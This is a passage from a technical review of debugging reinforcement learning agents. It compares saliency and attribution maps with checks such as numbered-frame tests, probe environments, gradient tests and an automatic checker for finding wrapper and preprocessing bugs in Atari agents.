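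The paper also puts preprocessing mismatches, in which the program prepares test images differently from training images, in the same category as unfamiliar inputs. The appendix calls this bug common and formally defines it, but the paper reports no experiment on it. The results for unfamiliar inputs are a poor substitute because that experiment compares different networks on the same image, whereas a preprocessing mismatch changes the image given to a single network.

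The measure would also have missed some mismatches, because Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the maps to a common range before calculating the SSIM. For example, a bug that divides by 255 twice can make every score in a contribution map 255 times smaller, and the rescaling could hide that change.

### What the testers relied on

The same paper includes a study in which 54 participants, most with some machine learning experience, acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each classifier, they saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how ready it was for sale. One classifier worked normally. Another was trained on random labels, a third had a reset output layer, a fourth was tested on breeds that were not in its training data, and a fifth had learned to associate each breed with a background, such as beagles with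 canyons.

Participants clearly rejected the classifiers with random labels, a reset layer or unknown breeds. When they gave reasons, they mostly cited the wrong predictions, not the maps. They were less sure about the classifier that used the background. The table compares its average rating with the healthy classifier's.

| Map shown | Healthy classifier | Classifier that used the background |
|---|---|---|
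| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The researchers tested the background classifier on pictures with the familiar backgrounds, so its predictions were presumably mostly correct. With the first two types of map, participants still rated this classifier well below the healthy one, and most said that the maps didn't highlight the part they expected. This is the study's best evidence that maps help people find bugs. But with integrated gradients, the faulty classifier got a slightly higher average rating than the healthy one. The study also had no group without maps, and participants could have become suspicious just by noticing that every beagle stood in a canyon.

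Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are a familiar subject. An agent's mistakes are usually harder to see. A single move left in Breakout is not obviously wrong, and the students in the hint-pixel survey got little help from watching the agents play. Maps might therefore matter more for agents than for dog-breed classifiers, but we can't tell from this study.

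Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, criticise the use of reset weights as test bugs, because they make the predictions wrong and ordinary performance figures already reveal them. Maps are more useful for models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. A fair test should plant bugs of that kind, confirm that the model has picked them up, and ensure that they aren't obvious from the raw data.

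They also object that most studies show people only examples in which the bug is active. For example, they trained a film review classifier on data from which they had removed every negative review containing the word "movie". Accuracy fell to 47.5%, or about chance, on test reviews containing that word. But those reviews made up less than 3.3% of the test set, and the maps of other reviews looked normal.

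The same problem arises with a frame stack that isn't emptied at a reset, because only the first three observations of each episode are wrong. If an episode has 1,000 observations, a developer who draws maps for 50 random ones has about a 14% chance of including a faulty one. Studies that pick the right examples in advance don't test whether a developer would find them.

### A Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own cannon

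For agents, the closest test to whether explanations reveal an erased object used altered game images rather than maps. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to generate a game image in which the agent would choose a different action. The image should differ as little as possible from the original, so the differences suggest what the agent's choice depends on.

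An encoder network compresses the original image. During training, a second network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the compressed version, while the encoder learns to prevent this. As a result, the compressed version contains the scenery but not the details that determine the action. A third network, the generator, learns to rebuild the image from the compressed version and the action probabilities. To make an explanation, the program changes the agent's internal representation until the desired action becomes more likely, and the generator produces the matching image.

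Olson and colleagues then tested whether non-experts in machine learning could identify a flawed agent. Participants did so more effectively with these images than with the nearest real game image or with no explanation. The study didn't compare these images with attribution maps, so it doesn't show whether a map would have worked as well.

The flawed agent apparently played Space Invaders without being able to see its own laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compares a newer method with that of Olson and colleagues and shows examples for such an agent. Neither method moved the cannon, even when the alternative action was the complete opposite of the original, whereas both sometimes changed it for a normal agent.

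This is expected. If an agent can't see the cannon, the cannon's position has no effect on the action, so the smallest change that produces a different action will leave the cannon where it is. A wrapper that cropped the bottom of the screen would have the same effect.

One image with an unmoved cannon is weak evidence of a bug, because the methods move the cannon only some of the time even for a healthy agent. If they moved it in a third of a healthy agent's images, it would stay unmoved in five images in a row about 13% of the time by chance. A developer would therefore need a larger set of images, preferably with a healthy agent for comparison.

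### Explanations in words for Crafter agents

Newer systems use a language model to select explanation tools and describe the results in plain language. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to test how well such descriptions match the agent. The benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world game in which the player collects resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Kim and colleagues trained three policies, one rewarded for finding diamonds, one rewarded for hoarding items and one penalised for attacking monsters. Each of the benchmark's 41 scenarios has a policy, a game state and a question about the policy's behaviour.

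To score an explanation, a language model derives five predictions from it. Each prediction pairs an edit to the game state with the action the policy is expected to take afterwards. A program makes the edit and runs the policy. The score is the share of correct predictions, so it depends on what the policy does, not on how plausible the explanation sounds.

The best existing approach, a dashboard that displays the outputs of the tools, scored 0.20. These tools include SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. A language model that wrote up the tool outputs without checking them scored 0.17, although its answers were rated almost perfect for fluency. Kim and colleagues' system splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones before answering. For example, to test the claim that the policy makes a pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron-related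 features and run the policy again. This system scored 0.46. When the language model reconsidered its draft without running such tests, it scored only 0.18.

The gain therefore came from testing the claims on the policy. Atrey and colleagues had recommended such tests for saliency maps. More than half of the predictions were still wrong. The benchmark is also limited because the language models that wrote and judged the explanations came from one family, and no human participants took part. An explanation that makes simple claims may also get easier tests than one that describes a broader strategy.

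CRAFTER-XAI-Bench doesn't contain planted bugs, but its three policies were trained on different rewards. It could therefore be a starting point for a test of reward bugs, where the system must work out from a policy's behaviour that its reward was not the intended one. It would be less suitable for wrapper bugs, because the system edits a state and runs the policy on the result, so a fault in the code that prepares the state for the policy could go unnoticed.

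### From classifiers to agents

Some of these results follow from the mathematics of the network, so they apply to agents without further experiments. The argument about shifted pixels involves only the first layer, so it holds whether the network classifies images or chooses actions. Multiplying a gradient by the input will also outline bright objects on a black screen in both kinds of network.

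The experimental results are less certain to carry over to a DQN. It has far fewer layers than the networks used for photographs, its input frames contain many small objects, and its outputs mix the value of the situation with the choice of action. Each difference could change how a method performs.

| Question | Image classifiers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Do plain gradients and Grad-CAM respond to random weights? | Yes | Likely, but neither Rosynski nor Huber and their colleagues tested it |
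| Does guided backpropagation respond? | Hardly, except in tests with several objects | Claimed, without a randomisation test |
| Do perturbation maps respond? | Huber and colleagues knew of no earlier test | Mostly, but the blur method responds little to the output layer |
| Does a harmless shift of the pixels change contribution maps? | Yes, unless the baseline shifts too | Yes, by the same derivation |
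| Do maps show a misleading cue in the image? | Yes, when the researchers know where to look | Yes for planted hint pixels |
| Do maps reveal wrong training signals? | Not for swapped labels | Beylier and colleagues could separate Pong agents with different rewards |
| Do maps reveal a preprocessing mismatch? | Named as a bug, but not tested | No controlled test in these studies |
| Do maps help people find a bug? | Sometimes, depending on the method | Somewhat in the hint-pixel survey |

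Swapped labels and changed rewards gave opposite results, probably because only the reward change made a different object relevant. A wrong label leaves the relevant object in the same place, so the map can stay the same while the answer changes. In Pong, the changed reward made a different ball worth hitting. A reward bug that keeps the same object relevant, such as a penalty where the developer meant a reward, might leave an unsigned map looking normal.

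None of these studies compared maps from the same agent with a correct and a faulty wrapper, or gave some developers the maps and others only the observations. There is therefore no measured estimate of how often a map would reveal a wrapper bug that developers would miss by looking at the observations alone.

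## How attribution fits among other debugging checks

Most of the wrapper bugs described so far have a decisive check that needs no map and often no trained network. These checks take seconds or minutes, so a developer should normally run them before drawing maps. But each check misses some bugs, and there are a few kinds that none of the checks catch.

### Looking at what enters the network

The easiest check is to display the array immediately before the network processes it. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, calls this the only "source of truth" and says it has revealed preprocessing problems more times than he can count.

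It matters where in the code the observations are displayed. OpenAI's function for playing a game through an agent's observations displays what the environment returns. Some training programs then stack the frames, rearrange the axes or divide by 255, and the display wouldn't show an error in those later steps. *Interactive Visualization For Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) notes that researchers debug policies using representations of the state that differ from the ones the agent receives.

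Someone who looks at the right array will probably notice a missing fish, a cropped edge or a scrambled frame. Other errors don't show in a picture. Many plotting programs stretch the brightness to fill the available range, so an image divided by 255 twice looks normal unless the developer also prints the pixel values. Duplicated frames look fine until someone puts them side by side. Rewards and end-of-episode signals aren't in the picture.

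Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes losing a couple of months to mistakes in the normalisation of rewards and pixels. The network that received the pixels was predicting accurately, so nothing suggested a problem with its input. But training went much better with the differences between frames as input, and Rahtz wondered why this helped so much in such a simple environment. Subtracting frames sets the unchanging background to zero, which hinted at a normalisation problem. Printing the range of the pixel values and rewards would probably have been a quicker way to find it. A contribution map might also have helped, because a background far from zero can receive its own contribution scores, but Rahtz doesn't mention drawing one.

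Reading the code is another check that takes little effort. OpenAI found the missing fish by looking at images, but found most of the bugs described in the same account by going over the code several times and asking what could go wrong with each line.

### Sending numbered frames through the wrappers

A numbered-frame test replaces the game with a fake environment whose screens are plain grey, starting at grey level 0 after a reset and rising by 1 with each frame. The developer sends these screens through the real wrappers and reads the output. If the wrappers use a frame skip of four, a maximum over two frames and a stack of four, the stack after four steps should contain 4, 8, 12 and 16, from oldest to newest (before any division by 255).

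| Fault | Numbers in the stack after four steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4, 8, 12, 16 |
| Four references to one array | 16, 16, 16, 16 |
| Order reversed | 16, 12, 8, 4 |
| Two frame-skipping wrappers | 16, 32, 48, 64 |
| Green weight of 0.047 instead of 0.587 | 2, 4, 6, 7 |
| Reshape in place of a transpose | All four numbers mixed within each frame |

To check the reset, the developer starts a second episode at grey level 100. If the first observation contains frames at grey levels 8, 12, 16 and 100, the wrapper has kept frames from the old episode.

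Poorly chosen test frames can hide a bug. If the frame values increase, the newer of two frames is always brighter, so the test gives the same result with or without the maximum step. Counting down from 255 fixes this. The last two frames of the first step are then 252 and 251, and a correct wrapper keeps 252. Plain frames also look the same when the axes are swapped, so the test needs a bright mark in the top right corner, which a transposition moves to the bottom left. Swapping red and blue doesn't change grey frames either, because the three weights still add up to 1. A red patch of level 200 should become 60, but it becomes 23 if the colours are swapped.

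This test can run automatically after every code change, whereas a person has to look at the images. Its main weakness is that it uses a fake environment, so if the real emulator already skips frames, the numbers will be correct in the test but wrong in training. Comparing the emulator's own frame count before and after a single step catches this problem.

### Tiny environments with known answers

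Some faults in a training program, such as a lost end-of-episode signal, can't be found by inspecting the observation. A developer can find them by training the agent on a problem so small that the right answer is known in advance. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for the AgileRL software library, recommends Andy Jones's guide to the same topic and supplies ready-made "probe environments" of this kind for images and lists of numbers.

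The simplest one in AgileRL's *Probe Environments* has one possible observation, one action and a constant reward of 1. The correct value, 1.0, is written in the code. It's 1.0 only because the episode ends after one step. If the training program loses the end-of-episode signal, the target becomes $1 + \gamma v$, where $v$ is the current estimate, and the estimate climbs towards

$v = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$

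With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100, so a value that keeps rising past 1 points directly to the fault. Harder probes can make the reward depend on the observation, delay it by a step, or make it depend on the action. If each probe adds only one difficulty, the first one to fail narrows down where the bug is.

A probe can also test the frame stack. Suppose a square moves left or right across an otherwise black screen for four steps, and the agent's last action earns +1 if it matches the direction and −1 if it doesn't. The square's final position has to be random and unrelated to its direction, or the agent could guess the direction from one frame. An agent can learn to average 1 if the stack works, but can't do better than 0 if the stack holds four identical frames.

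This probe would also catch a mistake that PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* warns about. Image classification programs often mirror training images at random to add variety, but mirroring an agent's frame left to right may require mirroring the correct action too. If the code mirrors only the frames, they still look plausible, and a map can still highlight the ball. In the probe, an agent trained on such frames would get contradictory training examples and average about 0.

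Probes miss bugs specific to the real game. For example, a probe that shows a square on a black background can't test whether the greyscale conversion keeps the fish in Seaquest visible.

### The gradient as a pass-or-fail test

*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* also describes a check that uses attribution without heat maps. The developer gives the network a batch of examples, sums the outputs for one of them, and runs the backward pass from this sum to the input. The gradient should be non-zero for that example and exactly zero for every other. If it is non-zero for any other example, some operation has mixed the examples together. Karpathy has run into this bug a few times, for instance when someone reshaped an array that needed a transpose. The network typically still trains well enough, because it learns to ignore the data from other examples.

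Two parallel games, A and B, with two frames each, illustrate the test. Suppose the program stores one row per frame, (A1, B1) and (A2, B2), but the network should receive one row per game, (A1, A2) and (B1, B2). If the program tries to convert between them with a reshape, nothing changes because the array is already two-by-two, and the row meant for game A contains A1 and B1. The output for game A then has a non-zero gradient with respect to B1, so the test fails. The gradient has to be taken with respect to the array before the reshape, because afterwards the mixed row looks like any other example.

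The same idea works for an agent with a recurrent layer. Its output at any step should have zero gradient with respect to later observations and those from before the last reset. A non-zero gradient across a reset means the program did not clear the network's memory. For a frame stack, each of the four frames should have some non-zero gradient, since a frame with none never reaches the output.

The test's big advantage over a saliency map is that the developer knows the correct result beforehand. It also works on an untrained network. A zero can occur by accident when the relevant ReLUs are inactive, so it's best to repeat the test with several random inputs. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using the whole batch, mixes examples on purpose during training, so it has to be switched to evaluation mode.

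However, the test covers only code that gradients can pass through, which excludes most image wrappers. It also checks only which inputs the output depends on, not whether their contents are correct, so a stack of four identical frames passes.

### Automatic checkers

RLExplorer, a tool by Bouchoucha and colleagues, monitors a training run and issues warnings with likely causes. It checks the actions, rewards, observations, episode lengths, exploration rate and value targets, and it checks whether the program updates a DQN's target network on schedule. It also checks the network's weights, gradients and loss. Some checks apply only early in training and others only late. For example, rewards should vary a lot at first and stabilize later.

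It has few checks on observations. It warns if a value is outside −10 to 10 or if the same observations keep recurring in the last fifth of the episodes. It also checks the environment's outputs for infinite or undefined numbers. The range check would catch pixels that were not divided by 255, but not pixels divided twice, which stay close to zero, or a missing fish. Duplicated frames should not trigger the repetition check either, as long as the picture changes from one step to the next.

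Bouchoucha and colleagues tested the tool on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, which contained 12 known faults. It diagnosed 10 of them, or 83%, and made the programs about 16% slower on average. The two it missed were a wrong calculation of the discounted reward and a missing ReLU. Nine of the programs trained on CartPole, a pole-balancing task whose observation is a short list of numbers, and only one trained on an Atari game. Two of the faults it found concerned the end of an episode, but none of the 12 involved preprocessing or frame stacking, so the detection rate doesn't show how well the tool would find a bug in observation code.

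They also asked 15 practitioners to debug a program with five planted faults, all in the training code. In 15 minutes without the tool, participants diagnosed 0.87 faults on average. They then got 10 minutes with it and diagnosed another 3.13. Participants always used the tool second, when they already knew the program, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, which makes the task easier than real debugging.

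Gou and Lu's experiments with corrupted observations and rewards are closer to the bugs discussed here, but none of their tasks used images.

### Attribution tracked over training

An automatic checker could also record attribution. Beylier and colleagues show how this might work, although they designed their method to study learning rather than to find bugs. They measure each object's relevance at regular intervals during training, using the same 50 observations each time, so any change in the relevance profile must come from the network's weights.

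They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, the early shift of relevance to the ball and paddle came before the rewards noticeably improved. This is better evidence that maps can change before the learning curve does than the single agent that Rosynski and colleagues had saved early in training. DQN stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. In the profiles, a larger buffer raised the share of relevance on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. Agents with smaller buffers coped better when the researchers changed the bricks' colour.

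In another task, a simulated arm had to press one of four buttons. The agents relied mostly on proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position and movement, perhaps because the buttons were always in the same places. Agents trained with the buttons moved at random gave more relevance to the sight of them. But these agents averaged −4.5 points, compared with 76.4 for the others, so the comparison is between agents that had learned the task and agents that largely hadn't. A repeat with gradient maps found a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

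None of these findings was a bug outside the network. The rewards in the Pong experiments differed by design, the buffer size is a training setting, and the fixed buttons are part of the task. The button case comes closest, because a redundant source of information can mislead an agent much as a leak can.

The method would need changes before it could find wrapper bugs. For moving objects in Atari games, the labels come from positions in the console's memory, so the profile could still score an object that a wrapper had erased. The profile also groups scores by object, but a developer could treat each of the four stacked frames as an "object" and plot their shares over training. If the newest frame's share never becomes clearly larger than the others, the frame stack is worth checking.

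### A worked case

The following example is invented, but its steps are based on the results described so far. A developer trains a DQN on Ms. Pac-Man, and the score levels off well below published results. The input image looks right. The developer draws a gradient map for each of the four input frames. The frames account for 27%, 24%, 26% and 23% of the total gradient, and their maps have highlights in the same places, mostly with the same signs.

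Two plausible explanations are that the frames are identical, in which case training can't separate their weights, or that the stack is correct and the game needs little information about motion. Even a correct stack contains four similar pictures and could produce four similar maps, because most of the maze never moves and the player and ghosts move only a short way between frames. More maps of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Training an agent on single frames and finding that it scores the same won't either, since we would expect the same score under either explanation.

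The numbered-frame test shows in a few seconds that the stack is wrong, because it returns 16, 16, 16, 16 instead of 4, 8, 12, 16. To find the cause, the developer prints the output of each wrapper at every step. The resizing wrapper produces 4, 8, 12 and 16 in turn, which looks correct. But it writes each new frame into the same array, and the stacking code stores that array with `frames.append(frame)`, so all four entries refer to the latest picture. Storing a copy with `frames.append(frame.copy())` fixes the bug, and the test then returns the right numbers.

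Testing the old network won't show whether the repair helps, because it was trained only on inputs whose frames were all identical. A moving ghost now appears in several places at once in its input, so its score could even fall. The developer has to retrain more than once, because results vary between runs. When Rahtz reran a configuration that had worked, only one of three attempts succeeded. Suppose the developer trains five agents with the faulty wrapper and five with the repaired one. If the repair made no difference, all five agents with the repaired wrapper would outscore all five others by chance once in 252 such comparisons. With three agents of each kind, this would happen once in 20.

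Ten training runs take much more computation than the test with numbered frames. By Rahtz's figures from 2018, one Pong agent took 10 hours on 16 processor cores, so ten would take 1,600 core-hours. But the test establishes only that the bug exists, and retraining is how to find out whether it caused the plateau. If the scores hadn't improved, both explanations might have been true: the frames were identical, and playing the game hardly depended on differences between them.

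In this case, the map suggested a test. A developer who already ran numbered frames after every code change would not have needed the map.

### When a map earns its cost

A gradient map takes almost no computing time, but the developer needs time to interpret it and follow up false leads. The table compares the checks on six faults. Only RLExplorer's result on episode endings comes from experiments; the other entries follow from how the checks work.

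| Fault | Viewing the array | Numbered frames | Tiny environment | Gradient test | RLExplorer | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object lost in greyscale conversion | Yes | With patches in the object's colours | No | No | No | A gap, if drawn on the observation |
| Identical frames | If shown side by side | Yes | If the answer depends on motion | No | No | A hint |
| Pixels divided by 255 twice | If the values are printed | Yes | Perhaps, through slow learning | No | No | A hint |
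| Data mixed between parallel games | Hard to see | If each game has its own numbers | Perhaps | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Lost end-of-episode signal | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, in two programs | No |
| Reliance on a leaked cue | The cue, but not its use | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A map is most useful for the case in the last row, because the input can look right to a person when everything in it belongs there, as the scoreboard does in Sonic the Hedgehog.

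Maps are also useful when an agent's score is acceptable, because the developer then has no other reason to look for a bug. This was true of Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel agents. It is worth drawing a few maps before moving an agent to a new environment, where a leaked cue may no longer be available.

A leak can also be too faint for a person to notice. Suppose one pixel is a single grey level brighter whenever a certain action is correct. After scaling, the difference is 1/255, so it raises the action's logit by 1 only if the gradient at that pixel is 255. A ball of four pixels with a brightness of 0.8 has the same effect with a gradient of only about 0.3 per pixel. On a gradient map, the leaking pixel would be about 800 times as strong as each pixel of the ball, and probably the only thing visible. Training may never produce such a large gradient, but then the agent isn't using the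 leak. If the same faint difference covers a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, a gradient of 2.55 per pixel is enough. A network could learn this smaller gradient much more easily, and a person looking at the frame would still be unlikely to see the patch.
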